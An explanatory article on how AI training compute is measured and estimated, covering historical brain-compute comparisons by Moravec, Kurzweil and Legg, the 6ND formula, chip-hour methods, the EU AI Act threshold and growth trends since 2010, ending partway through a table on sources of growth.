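# AI training compute and the human brain: estimates, growth and what they imply for forecasts

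## What is counted, and why compare it with a brain?

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic computers do to produce an artificial intelligence (AI) model. It has grown enormously since the early 2010s, and models trained with more of it have generally been better, so forecasters use it to guess when AI will be able to do most of what people can do. To make that guess, they need some idea of how much compute is enough. The human brain is the only system known to do all of this already, so since the 1970s a number of researchers have tried to express its work as a quantity of arithmetic and work out when computers would supply as much.

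### Operations, totals and rates

Compute is counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is an addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers that a computer holds in a format like scientific notation. For example, multiplying 3.2 by 1.5 takes one FLOP. This definition comes from *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020), a summary of a long study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

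The quantities are so large that people write them as powers of ten. 1e15 means ten to the power fifteen, or a one followed by fifteen zeros. Adding one to the exponent multiplies the number by ten, which is one order of magnitude, so 1e17 is a hundred times 1e15.

FLOP is a total number of floating-point operations, like a distance in miles, while FLOP/s is the number performed per second, a rate like miles per hour. A chip running at 1e15 FLOP/s performs about 8.6e19 FLOP in a day (86,400 seconds). A chip a tenth as fast takes ten days to perform the same total, and ten of the faster chips take 2.4 hours. Older texts often write "FLOPS" for the rate, which is easily confused with "FLOPs", the plural of the total.

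Carlsmith gives two figures from 2020 for how fast real machines run. A V100, a graphics processor (GPU) that cost about $10,000, ran at up to 1e14 FLOP/s. Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that cost about $1 billion, ran at about 4e17 FLOP/s. Neither figure covers memory or the speed at which data moves in and out of it, and too little of either can slow a machine even when it has arithmetic capacity to spare.

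### Parameters, tokens, training and inference

Most current AI systems are neural networks. A neural network is in effect a very long formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. A language model is a neural network that processes text in units called tokens, which are somewhat shorter than a word on average. Given a sequence of tokens, the model uses its parameters in a series of multiplications and additions to calculate a probability for each token that might come next.

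Training is the process that sets the parameters. The computer runs the model on a piece of text, compares its prediction with the actual next token, calculates which way to move each parameter to reduce the error, and moves them all slightly. For a large model, it repeats this over trillions of tokens. Inference means running the model after training, with the parameters fixed. A training run happens once, so a total in FLOP describes it well. Inference continues for as long as anybody uses the model, so a rate is usually more useful.

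More training compute has tended to give better models because it allows for more parameters and more training data. With more parameters, a model can capture finer regularities in its data, and training on more tokens provides more evidence for setting those parameters. Researchers who train models at different scales find that prediction error falls along a smooth curve as compute grows. Each tenfold increase cuts the reducible error (the part that training can remove) by a roughly constant fraction, provided that parameters and data grow together. This pattern is empirical, and no accepted theory guarantees that it will continue. It is also harder to predict which practical skills a model will gain from a given fall in prediction error.

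### Moravec's retina

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, began comparing computers with the brain because his own computer was too slow. In the early 1970s he was trying to get a mainframe to see in stereo, and it couldn't come close to doing so in real time. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, held that existing computers were fast enough for human-level intelligence and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) describes how he set out to estimate the shortfall. He compared switching operations in the brain with switching in computer circuits and got about 1e12 operations per second. AI researchers' machines then managed a million.

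In the mid-1980s Moravec replaced this with a more careful calculation that starts from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. His 1999 magazine article *Rise of the Robots* sets out the steps. The retina processes about a million small regions of the image and detects an edge or a movement about ten times per second in each. Moravec knew from his own robot-vision programs that one such detection takes a computer at least 100 instructions. A million times ten times 100 gives 1e9 instructions per second for the retina. The brain weighs 1,500 grams, about 75,000 times as much as the 0.02 grams of processing circuitry in the retina, so scaling by weight gives roughly 1e14 instructions per second for the whole brain.

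Moravec's estimate depends heavily on how he scales from the retina to the whole brain. In his book *Mind Children* (1988), he scaled by number of neurons and got 1e13. He later scaled by size instead, reasoning that neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina, and his estimate rose tenfold even though his retina figure didn't change.

Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, uses chess as an outside check on his estimate of the brain's computing power. He rates the special-purpose chips of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, as equivalent to 3e12 instructions per second, or about a thirtieth of a brain. If Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, the two were evenly matched, as the result suggested. Moravec calls that fraction plausible, but he has no separate measurement of it, and it is the fraction needed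 to make his estimate fit the result.

### Did the date move from 2010 to 2040?

Moravec's original texts do not support his reputation for forecasts that slip, or the dates attributed to him in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a forecasting model from the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. According to the model, he predicted in 1988 that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a machine with the full range of human mental abilities) would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 that it would arrive in 2040.

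*Mind Children* predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would reach the necessary 1e13 operations per second before 2010, and that a $1,000 personal computer would have the same power by 2030. It predicted the intelligent machine itself, a robot with perception and movement about as good as a person's and far better reasoning, within half a century, which means the late 2030s. Three years later, Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, predicted robots that reason like people between 2030 and 2040. The 1999 article gives 2040 as the date by which a freely moving machine will have human intellectual capabilities, although the line under its headline says 2050. The date for the machine therefore hardly moved in eleven years. The supposed slip of thirty years comes from comparing a date for hardware with a date for what the hardware would do.

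The hardware forecast came true early. Moravec records that in 2004 Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers for about six million dollars and measured more than 1e13 operations per second. By then he had raised his estimate for the brain to 1e14.

Moravec gave dates for cheap machines as well as for supercomputers because advances in computing did not always reach AI research. Computing became vastly cheaper between 1960 and 1990, but research budgets shrank just as fast, so a typical AI program still ran at about a million instructions per second. He also doubted that anyone would devote a $20 million supercomputer to imitating one human being when millions of real ones were available for less. On that view, the date depends on the price of computing much more than on the speed of the fastest machine.

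### Kurzweil's connections and Legg's date

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer, estimated the brain's computation from its wiring. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) multiplies 1e11 neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2e16 calculations per second. Kurzweil expected supercomputers to reach that rate by 2010 and personal computers around 2020, though the essay's formula gives 2023 for a $1,000 machine. In *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, which seems to date from about 1992, he had used the same estimate and expected a personal computer to reach it by 2012. His forecast for personal computers therefore slipped by about ten years over roughly a decade, with no change in his estimate of the brain.

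Uncertainty about the brain did not much trouble Kurzweil, because he believed that computing power per dollar was doubling every year. At that rate, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten moves his predicted date by a little more than three years. Even the gap between Moravec's 1e14 and Kurzweil's own 2e16, a factor of 200, comes to less than eight years. When he halved his figure to 1e16 in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the date stayed at 2023.

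The argument depends on the doubling rate, which did not hold. At the price Carlsmith gives for the V100, $1,000 bought about 1e13 FLOP/s in 2020, some 2,000 times less than Kurzweil expected for that year. Kurzweil counted calculations, which are not exactly FLOP, and data-centre processors are expensive for the arithmetic they do, but neither point explains a gap that large.

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, is usually grouped with these forecasters, but he did not derive his date from an estimate of the brain's computing power. In his blog post *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg (2009) took 2025 as the most likely year for roughly human-level AGI and 2028 as the mean of his distribution, with 90% of the probability between 2018 and 2036. He extrapolated the speed of supercomputers to 1e18 FLOP/s by 2020 (Fugaku came within a factor of three), but he thought that computing power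 had already stopped being the obstacle. He believed that researchers still had to find the right algorithms, and that more computing power would help them search and let less efficient algorithms succeed. Carl Shulman, replying under the post, asked how Legg could be so confident of such a narrow range when others with similar knowledge disagreed. Legg answered that the few people he had asked gave similar dates, but admitted that this sample was quite likely biased.

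Shane Legg has stayed close to his earlier forecast. According to The Decoder's article *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he now gives even odds that by 2028 there will be an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* finds the record of all three surprisingly good compared with what their contemporaries would probably have said. That seems fair, but the forecasts only look reasonable so far and have not yet come true, because most of the dates for human-level machines are still in the future. Legg's most likely year has passed without any agreement that such a machine exists, and his range runs for another decade.

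### From running a system to training one

Legg's post also mentions that a personal computer with two high-end graphics cards could by then do about 1e13 FLOP/s, the speed Moravec had estimated for the human brain in 1988. Personal computers had reached that speed well ahead of Moravec's schedule, but nobody had a program that would make one behave like a person.

Moravec and Kurzweil had both foreseen this difficulty. Kurzweil called the hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition" and expected engineers to get the software by scanning brains and copying their design. In Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), he thought they would have largely mastered it by 2029. Moravec expected robotics to develop the software in stages, roughly as evolution had done with animals. But these guesses were separate from the hardware projections and weren't based on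 any quantity of computation.

In machine learning, training turns computation and data into software that nobody would know how to write by hand, as Carlsmith observes, so a forecast that includes training computation also starts to account for the difficulty of producing the software. Training can take far more computation than running the finished program. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, trained on about five million games, many more than any person could play in a lifetime. In 1998, Moravec described factory computers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the one inside a robot, that would process the training data and produce a program for any number of robots with modest processors. But he still based his forecast dates on the speed of the machine that would run the program.

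Later forecasters asked instead how much compute it would take to train a capable system, and when somebody could afford that much. The brain's speed still mattered, because training consists largely of running the system over and over, so a system that takes more arithmetic to run also takes more to train. Carlsmith estimated the brain's speed partly to supply that input to his colleague Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 report is the best-known forecast of this kind. He thinks it more likely than not that 1e15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software.

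Two comparisons between computers and brains use the same units on both sides. The first compares two rates, the FLOP/s of a computer running an AI system and the FLOP/s that would match a working brain. It bears on whether a given machine is fast enough to run something as capable as a person, if the software existed. The second compares two totals, the FLOP of a whole training run and the FLOP a brain would perform over some period of learning. It bears on how much computation might go into producing such software.

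To compare a training run's total FLOP with a brain's speed in FLOP/s, we have to choose how long the brain runs. A brain that works at 1e15 FLOP/s performs about 8.6e19 FLOP in a day, 3e22 in a year and 3e24 in a century. A training run of 3e22 FLOP therefore matches one year of such a brain's activity. Choosing a century instead of a year raises the brain's total a hundredfold, as much as assuming a brain a hundred times faster.

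## How is the compute of a training run estimated?

One way to estimate a training run's total compute is to count the operations that the model's size and the amount of data require. The other is to multiply the speed of the computers by the time they ran. If a developer publishes enough for both calculations, outsiders can check one against the other.

### Six operations per parameter per token

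Most of the arithmetic in a language model consists of multiplying by parameters. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, and each layer multiplies those numbers by its parameters and adds up the products. Each parameter therefore takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP. Many chips do both in a single step, but their makers still count two operations when they state a speed. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, follows the same convention in *Estimation*, the manual for its database of training runs.

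Running the model forward over one token thus takes about 2N FLOP, where N is the number of parameters. Training also needs a backward pass to work out how to adjust the parameters. The computer goes through the layers in reverse order and does two multiplications at each layer, both about as large as the one it did going forward. One gives the effect of the layer's parameters on the error. The other gives the effect of the layer's inputs, which the computer needs before it can deal with the layer below. The backward pass therefore adds about 4N. Over D training tokens, the two passes come to:

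training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

D counts a token each time the model trains on it, including repeats. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission applies the European Union's AI Act, describe a model that was trained on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times. For that model, D is about 10 trillion.

N should count only the active parameters, meaning those used to process a given token, which in some networks are a minority of the total. A mixture-of-experts model splits parts of its layers into many blocks, called experts, and a small routing network selects a few of them for each token. The other experts take up memory but perform no arithmetic on that token. Reiner Pope, who runs the chip start-up MatX, told Dwarkesh Patel in an interview that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model of this type, has about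 37 billion active parameters out of 700 billion. Using 700 billion in the formula would make the estimate about nineteen times too high.

### What the formula leaves out

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which have a step called attention in which each token draws on the tokens before it. The computer compares the token's list of numbers with the list for every earlier token, then takes a weighted average over them. This multiplies numbers from the text by one another instead of by parameters, so 6ND doesn't include it. The compute attention takes per token grows with the context, the length of text the model handles at once.

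The omitted attention compute grows with the length of the context. If each token is a list of d numbers, comparing it with one earlier token takes about 2d FLOP, and adding that earlier token to the average takes another 2d. A token in a context of L tokens has L/2 earlier tokens on average, so attention takes about 2Ld FLOP per token in each layer. A standard layer also has about 12d² parameters, which take 24d² FLOP per token. Attention therefore adds a fraction of roughly L/(12d) to the total. In Llama 3.1 405B, the largest language model Meta released in July 2024, d is 16,384. Attention adds about 4% at a context of 8,192 tokens, which Meta used for most of the training, and about two-thirds at 131,072 tokens, the longest context the model supports.

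This test should compare d, the width of the model, with a twelfth of the context. The European Commission instead treats the formula as sound when the number of parameters is much larger than a twelfth of the context, though it probably meant d. A model with one billion parameters would then wrongly pass at a context of several million tokens, where attention would use far more compute than everything else.

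The formula 6ND can also overestimate the compute used to train small models. A language model begins by looking up each token in a table of stored numbers, which count as parameters even though looking them up takes no arithmetic. Epoch AI estimated, layer by layer, that training the translation model in *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, took 7.0e18 FLOP. The model has 213 million parameters and trained on 7.5 billion tokens, so 6ND gives 9.6e18, which is more than a third too high. Excluding the 62 million parameters in its lookup tables gives 6.8e18. The error is smaller in larger models, because the tables hold a smaller share of the parameters, about half a per cent in Llama 3.1 405B.

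Chips also do some of their work twice. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, and a large model produces more of them than the chips can store. Engineers therefore often have the chips discard some results and recalculate them later. If the chips repeat the whole forward pass, they perform 8 operations per parameter per token instead of 6. Estimates normally leave out the extra 2 because repeating the calculations saves memory but does not train the model any further.

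### Counting the chips

The hardware method multiplies four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s × utilisation

Peak FLOP/s is the chip's maximum speed according to its maker. Utilisation is the share of that speed the training run achieves, which Epoch AI puts at around 30–50% for large runs. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. A forum comment, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, compares published figures and finds that utilisation has varied by less than a factor of two in six years. It attributes this to the growth of clusters, where the extra communication between chips has offset most of the gains from better software.

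Epoch AI illustrates the method with ImageGPT, an image-generating model. OpenAI disclosed that the large version took roughly 2,500 V100-days, the equivalent of 2,500 V100 chips running for one day. At a peak of 1.25e14 FLOP/s per chip and a utilisation of 30%, that comes to 8.1e21 FLOP. OpenAI did not state the utilisation or the number format, so both are assumptions.

The number format matters because a chip works faster on numbers with fewer bits. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses peak speeds of 9.89e14 FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers and 1.513e15 FLOP/s for 8-bit numbers on Nvidia's H800, the version of the H100 chip made for the Chinese market. On older chips the gap can be larger. The developers of MedBERT, a medical language model, trained it for a week on one V100 but didn't say which format they used or whether they used the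 chip's special circuits for multiplying matrices. Epoch AI estimates that this alone makes the training compute uncertain by a factor of four. When adding up a run's total compute, both Epoch AI and the European Commission count an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one.

Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can, because the hardware method usually requires a guess at utilisation. An example from the European Commission shows how far off that guess can be. For an unnamed language model with one billion parameters, the Commission starts from 370,000 H100-hours, assumes 50% utilisation and gets 6.5e23 FLOP. By the 6ND formula, the model would have needed about 108 trillion training tokens to reach that total. That is three times the highest count the Commission gives for any other language model in its examples, 36 trillion. With 36 trillion tokens, utilisation would have been about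 16%. Either the chips ran much less efficiently than the Commission assumed, or many of the hours went on something other than training this model.

### Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3

Meta and DeepSeek published the inputs for both methods. Meta reported 30.84 million H100-hours for Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek reported 2.664 million H800-hours for DeepSeek-V3's pre-training, the long first stage of training on large amounts of text. The H100 and H800 have the same peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic.

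| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 405 billion | 37 billion |
| Training tokens | 15.6 trillion | 14.8 trillion |
| Training compute by 6ND | 3.8e25 FLOP | 3.3e24 FLOP |
| Chip-hours | 30.84 million | 2.664 million |
| FLOP in those hours at full 16-bit peak | 1.1e26 | 9.5e24 |
| Implied utilisation | 35% | 35% |

Both results fall within the usual range, which is good evidence that the published figures are consistent with each other. An estimate from chip-hours alone, assuming 30–50% utilisation, would put Llama between 3.3e25 and 5.5e25 FLOP and DeepSeek-V3 between 2.8e24 and 4.7e24. Each model's counted total lies within its range.

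Meta measured a utilisation of 38–43% for Llama, somewhat above the 35% in the table, probably because the chip-hours include time that didn't contribute to training on the 15.6 trillion tokens, such as restarts after a chip failed. DeepSeek-V3's 35% is a good result, at the top of the 15–35% range that Denain and Wu assume for pre-training on H800s. They assume a low range because data moves more slowly within and between these chips than with H100s.

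DeepSeek did most of the large multiplications in 8-bit numbers, so utilisation should arguably be measured against the chips' 8-bit peak. Denain and Wu put that peak at 1.513e15 FLOP/s, which lowers utilisation from 35% to 23%. Their figure may be too low, since halving the number of bits normally doubles the peak on Nvidia chips of this generation. Doubling would give a peak of about 1.98e15 FLOP/s and utilisation of 17%. The choice of peak changes the utilisation figure but not the work the chips did or how long it took.

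The choice of peak can cause significant error when the total is unknown. Combining DeepSeek's chip-hours with an 8-bit peak and a utilisation of 35%, which is typical of 16-bit training, would give 5.1e24 or 6.6e24 FLOP, depending on which 8-bit peak is right. That is between 1.5 and 2 times the counted total. A utilisation figure is only usable with the peak it was measured against.

### Reinforcement learning

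The 6ND formula applies when the training text exists before training starts. In reinforcement learning, the model produces the text itself. For instance, it makes many attempts at a mathematics or programming problem, a program scores them, and training adjusts the parameters to favour what the successful attempts had in common.

Generating an attempt requires only forward passes, which take about 2N FLOP per token. Training on it takes another 6N, for a total of about 8N per token. Developers may train on only some of what the model generates. If they use a quarter of the tokens, training averages 1.5N per generated token, so generation accounts for more than half of the compute.

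Chip-hours are an especially poor guide to the compute used in reinforcement learning. A model writes one token at a time, and at every step the chips have to fetch its parameters and a stored record of the text so far from memory. Pope explains in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel that chips handling many texts at once can fetch the parameters once for all of them, but each text still needs its own record. The arithmetic units are therefore idle much of the time. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 5–20% for reinforcement learning in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix, which suggests how little outsiders know about the true figure. On their assumptions, a million H800-hours would give 5e23 to 1.2e24 FLOP in pre-training, but 4e22 to 7e23 in reinforcement learning. Even if a company reports spending the same chip time on both, the FLOP could differ by a factor of several.

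### Which computation belongs to the run?

Before the final run, a developer tests designs on smaller models, abandons some runs, and often has other models write or filter training text. Epoch AI's "training compute" covers the final run and excludes experiments. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs made up only about 10–23% of what three AI companies spent on computing for research and development.

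Whether to count the compute used for experiments depends on the purpose of the estimate. Developers need experiments to learn how to set up the final run, so a forecast of when someone will first build a new kind of system has more reason to include them. The final run alone is a better measure of the compute needed to repeat a known result, because developers who already have the lessons from earlier experiments can skip most of the trials. Those lessons carry over to later models and spread to competitors, and there is no obvious way to divide the compute spent on them among all the models that benefit.

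It is also unclear how to count training done after pre-training. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, by training DeepSeek-V3 further with reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts the two as one model because they share a single large training run. According to its estimation manual, Epoch AI's database includes a base model's pre-training compute in the total but has a separate column for fine-tuning compute. The choice of method made little difference while the later stages used little compute.

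Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the output of a larger one, makes the total depend even more on what one counts. Suppose a developer has Llama 3.1 405B write a trillion tokens and trains a model with 8 billion parameters on them. Training the small model takes 4.8e22 FLOP. Writing the text takes 8.1e23 FLOP, about seventeen times as much, because every token has to pass through the large model. Including the writing brings the total to 8.6e23 FLOP, and also including the large model's own training, which took 3.8e25 FLOP, brings it to 3.9e25.

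### What counts towards the European threshold

In the European Union, the boundary has legal consequences. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 1e25 FLOP. Its developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The European Commission's guidelines do not bind developers, but the Commission has said it will enforce the law according to them. It has had the power to impose fines since 2 August 2026.

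The European Commission generally counts all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities, including pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that directly changes the parameters. If a developer builds a model by averaging the parameters of existing models or by starting from them, the compute used to train those models also counts. So does the compute used to generate synthetic training data that the developer keeps private, including data it discards. For example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute used to generate all 100.

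The exceptions are considerable. Developers need not count tests of the finished model, or experiments whose only product is what people learn from them. They may also leave out failed attempts at generating data, recomputation to save memory, and the training of auxiliary models, such as those that score attempts in reinforcement learning. The compute used to generate synthetic data is exempt if anyone can download the data, because a developer may not be able to tell it from other public text. In distillation, the training of the larger model is also exempt.

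Under these rules, the small model in the example above comes to 8.6e23 FLOP. If its developer published the trillion tokens, the figure would fall to 4.8e22, even though the model and its training would be the same. If instead the developer kept the data private and had the large model generate ten tokens for each one it used, the total would rise to 8.1e24, close to the threshold. The guidelines do not explicitly mention attempts in reinforcement learning, but the general rule and the rule on private synthetic data both seem to cover them, including attempts the developer discards.

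Developers may use either method, provided that in their best judgement the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. A reported total of 1.0e25 FLOP can therefore mean anything from 7e24 to 1.3e25. Developers must make the estimate before the main pre-training run begins, and must notify the European Commission within two weeks if they expect to cross the threshold. The margin seems workable for a company that can measure its own utilisation. An outsider who assumes 40% utilisation when the true figure is between 30% and 50% could be off by up to 25% from that assumption alone. A 30% error would not change which side of the threshold Llama 3.1 405B or DeepSeek-V3 falls on, since the first is at nearly four times the threshold and the second at a third of it.

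*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, which dates from 2023, but that the Commission had not committed to doing so.

### Inferring an undisclosed total: Grok 4

For many of the largest models, developers don't publish parameter and token counts or chip-hours, so analysts have to estimate compute from scattered remarks about money or hardware, or from how well the model performs.

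A remark about cost can be enough for a rough estimate. Anthropic indicated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, from which Epoch AI infers that training used between 1.1e25 and 1.0e26 FLOP. The calculation converts the cost into hours of hardware time, then applies the hardware method. For example, if an H100 rents for $2 an hour, $30 million buys 15 million hours, which at 40% utilisation give 2.1e25 FLOP.

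Inference from performance estimates a model's compute from its test scores. For each test, Epoch AI fits a curve relating scores to compute across models whose compute it knows, then reads off the compute that would match the scores of a model whose compute is undisclosed. To check the method, it left out known models one at a time and estimated their compute from the rest. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with 90% of the errors between factors of 1.1 and 5. For DeepSeek-V2, a predecessor of DeepSeek-V3, the method gave 4.6e24 FLOP when the true figure was 1.0e24. The method overestimates compute when a developer gets more performance out of each operation than others do. Epoch AI does not apply it to reasoning models, whose scores also depend on how much computation they use while answering.

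Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, is a reasoning model, so its training compute has to be estimated from the hardware used to train it. Epoch AI puts the run at approximately 5e26 FLOP and calls it the largest known to date. A larger run would not appear in the ranking if its developer gave no clues about it.

Epoch AI has little information for estimating Grok 4's training compute. It starts from what it knows about the training of Grok 3, the previous model, and makes an assumption about how far xAI scaled it up. Its estimate is 246 million H100-hours, eight times as many as Meta reported for Llama 3.1 405B. Epoch AI warns that xAI's public statements are often vague and that the uncertainty is significant.

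A total of 5e26 FLOP looks somewhat high for Grok 4's 246 million H100-hours if the training used 16-bit numbers. At full 16-bit peak, those hours give 8.8e26 FLOP, so 5e26 implies a utilisation of 57%. That is above the usual range even for pre-training, and Grok 4 also had a good deal of reinforcement learning, which runs less efficiently. At 30–50% utilisation, the same hours give 2.6e26 to 4.4e26 FLOP. If half of them went to reinforcement learning at 5–20%, the total falls to between 1.5e26 and 3.1e26. If xAI trained in 8-bit numbers instead, the higher peak would bring the utilisation implied by 5e26 down to about 29%, which would resolve the discrepancy.

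According to Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, xAI said that it used ten times as much computing power on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. This ratio doesn't give a total for Grok 4 without the amount used on reinforcement learning for Grok 3. Epoch AI estimates Grok 3's total training compute at 4.6e26 FLOP. Assuming pre-training was equally large for both models, Grok 4's total would be 5.0e26 FLOP if reinforcement learning made up 1% of Grok 3's total, and 8.7e26 FLOP if it made up 10%. It is also unclear whether xAI was comparing FLOP or chip time.

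Epoch AI gives no error range for its estimate of 5e26 FLOP for Grok 4, but its estimation manual defines three confidence grades, each with a 90% interval. "Confident" means within a factor of 3, and covers cases where the analyst had to assume little more than the utilisation. "Likely" means within a factor of 10, for estimates with further gaps. "Speculative" means within a factor of 31, typically because the developer reported neither the hardware nor the training time. The Grok 4 estimate hardly qualifies as "Confident", since the chip-hours were themselves inferred. The "Likely" grade would put the run between 5e25 and 5e27 FLOP. The top of that range is hard to believe, because it would take nearly six times the estimated chip-hours even if every chip ran at its full 16-bit speed.

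## How fast has training compute grown?

The compute used in the largest training runs has grown roughly four- to fivefold a year since 2010. An estimate for a single model, such as Grok 4, may be several times too high or too low, but such errors have much less effect on a long trend. Epoch AI's figures for models released since 2010 span almost thirteen orders of magnitude, from 7.6e13 to 5e26 FLOP, so a tenfold error in one of them hardly changes the estimated growth rate.

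### Two growth rates

Epoch AI publishes separate growth rates for notable models of all kinds and for the largest language models. A model counts as notable if it set a new record on a recognised test, received more than 1,000 citations, was historically important or had many users. Epoch AI's headline reports that training compute for notable models has multiplied by 4.4 each year since 2010, which means it doubles every 5.6 months. The table beneath the headline gives 4.7 (90% confidence interval 4.3 to 5.2, from 428 models), or a doubling every 5.4 months. The headline probably dates from an earlier version of the data.

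The growth rate for frontier language models covers those that were among the five most compute-intensive at their release. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated in November 2026, puts the rate at 5 times a year since 2020, or a doubling every 5.2 months. In a September 2026 summary, Epoch AI gave a 90% interval of 4 to 6 times a year. Because growth compounds, five years at the upper rate would make training runs 7.6 times as large as five years at the lower rate.

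Both rates come from fitting a straight line to the logarithm of training compute against release date. For notable models, release date accounts for only 60% of the variation in that logarithm. For example, Google DeepMind released FGN, an earth-science model trained with 9.6e21 FLOP, in June 2025. Grok 4, released a month later, used about 50,000 times as much. The rate for notable models therefore describes a broad field in which many projects stay small, and the rate for frontier language models is the better guide to the largest runs.

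The intervals don't account for systematic error in the compute estimates, because Epoch AI assumes the estimates are unbiased. An error that grew over time would make the slope wrong, though the slope would not change if every estimate were too high by the same factor. A growing error is possible now that developers disclose less and analysts have to infer more.

### OpenAI's 3.4 months

In 2018 OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had been doubling every 3.4 months since 2012, which is a factor of 11.5 a year. People quoted this rate for years afterwards. OpenAI estimated that compute had grown 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero in 2017.

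The figure depended heavily on its last point, AlphaGo Zero, which learned from games it played against itself. Simulating those games took most of the compute. Epoch AI now lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5e20 FLOP, apparently counting the adjustments to the network but not the games. By that count, it used 1,400 times as much compute as AlexNet, which is growth of 4.2 times a year, and less than a tenth as much as GNMT, Google's translation system from the year before. What an analyst counts as part of a reinforcement learning run can change both the total and the growth rate.

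*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) replaced OpenAI's figure with an estimate from a larger sample of 98 notable models. Its three eras were the period before deep learning took off around 2010, the deep learning era, and an era of very large models from about 2016. It found that training compute grew 4.4 times a year from 2010 to 2022, with a 95% interval of 3.8 to 5.3. Over five years, that rate multiplies compute by about 1,600, while OpenAI's would multiply it by about 200,000. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* describes the database that grew out of the paper.

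### Which models and which years

Epoch AI repeated the analysis in May 2024 with 333 notable models, trying several samples and start dates. Its estimates of growth in training compute ranged from about 3 to almost 10 times a year.

| Models | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 2010 to June 2020 | 3.2 | 2.7–3.8 |
| Notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1 | 3.7–4.6 |
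| Notable models | February 2022 to May 2024 | 4.4 | 1.5–11.8 |
| Ten largest at release | 2010 to June 2020 | 6.9 | 5.9–8.0 |
| Ten largest at release | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3 | 4.9–5.7 |
| Ten largest at release | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2 | 3.6–4.9 |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5 | 7.4–12.2 |
| Ten largest language models | Mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0 | 3.1–7.3 |

The start date matters most for frontier models, whose training compute began growing more slowly around 2018. Epoch AI suggests, without much confidence, that early deep learning experiments used only a small part of the hardware researchers already had, so researchers could scale up quickly on small clusters once they saw that larger networks worked better. Beyond about 1e22 FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips, which took longer to get.

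Language models followed a similar pattern a little later. Their training compute started far below that of the largest game-playing and vision systems and caught up around the time of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in May 2020. A line fitted from 2017 gives growth of 9.5 times a year because it includes both the catch-up and the growth that followed. Extending that line into the future assumes that language models still have a gap to close.

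The growth rate also depends on how the frontier is defined. In 2022 the researchers counted a model as large-scale if its compute was at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for a two-year window, on a logarithmic scale. Applied to the 2024 data, that rule gives growth of 3.7 times a year instead of 5.3. The number of top models included makes little difference, since any cutoff from five to twenty gives 5.2 to 5.4. Individual outliers can matter more. The post-2018 rate of 4.2 leaves out AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master, although Epoch AI's 2024 compute figures for both still included their simulated games. Including the two models lowers the rate to 3.3, because the trend line then starts from a higher point.

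Growth rates estimated from only a few models are the least reliable. Training compute for OpenAI's flagship GPT models grew by an estimated factor of 10.9 a year, but that figure is based on only five models and its uncertainty interval runs from 4 to 63. The estimate falls to 5.3 when all of OpenAI's top models are included.

Epoch AI recommended summarizing these estimates as growth of 4 to 5 times a year. The choice among plausible frontier rates makes a noticeable but not huge difference to forecasts. Training compute takes 4.1 years to grow a thousandfold at 5.3 times a year, 4.8 years at 4.2 and 5.8 years at 3.3.

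### More chips, longer runs, faster chips

Training compute can grow only through more chips, longer runs, faster chips or higher utilisation. Epoch AI fitted separate trends to the number of chips, the length of runs and chip speed, using models released from 2018 onwards that were among the ten largest at release.

| Source of growth | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of growth |
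|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69 | 1.50–1.91 | about 40% |
| Length of the run | 1.53 | 1.37–1.71 | about a third |
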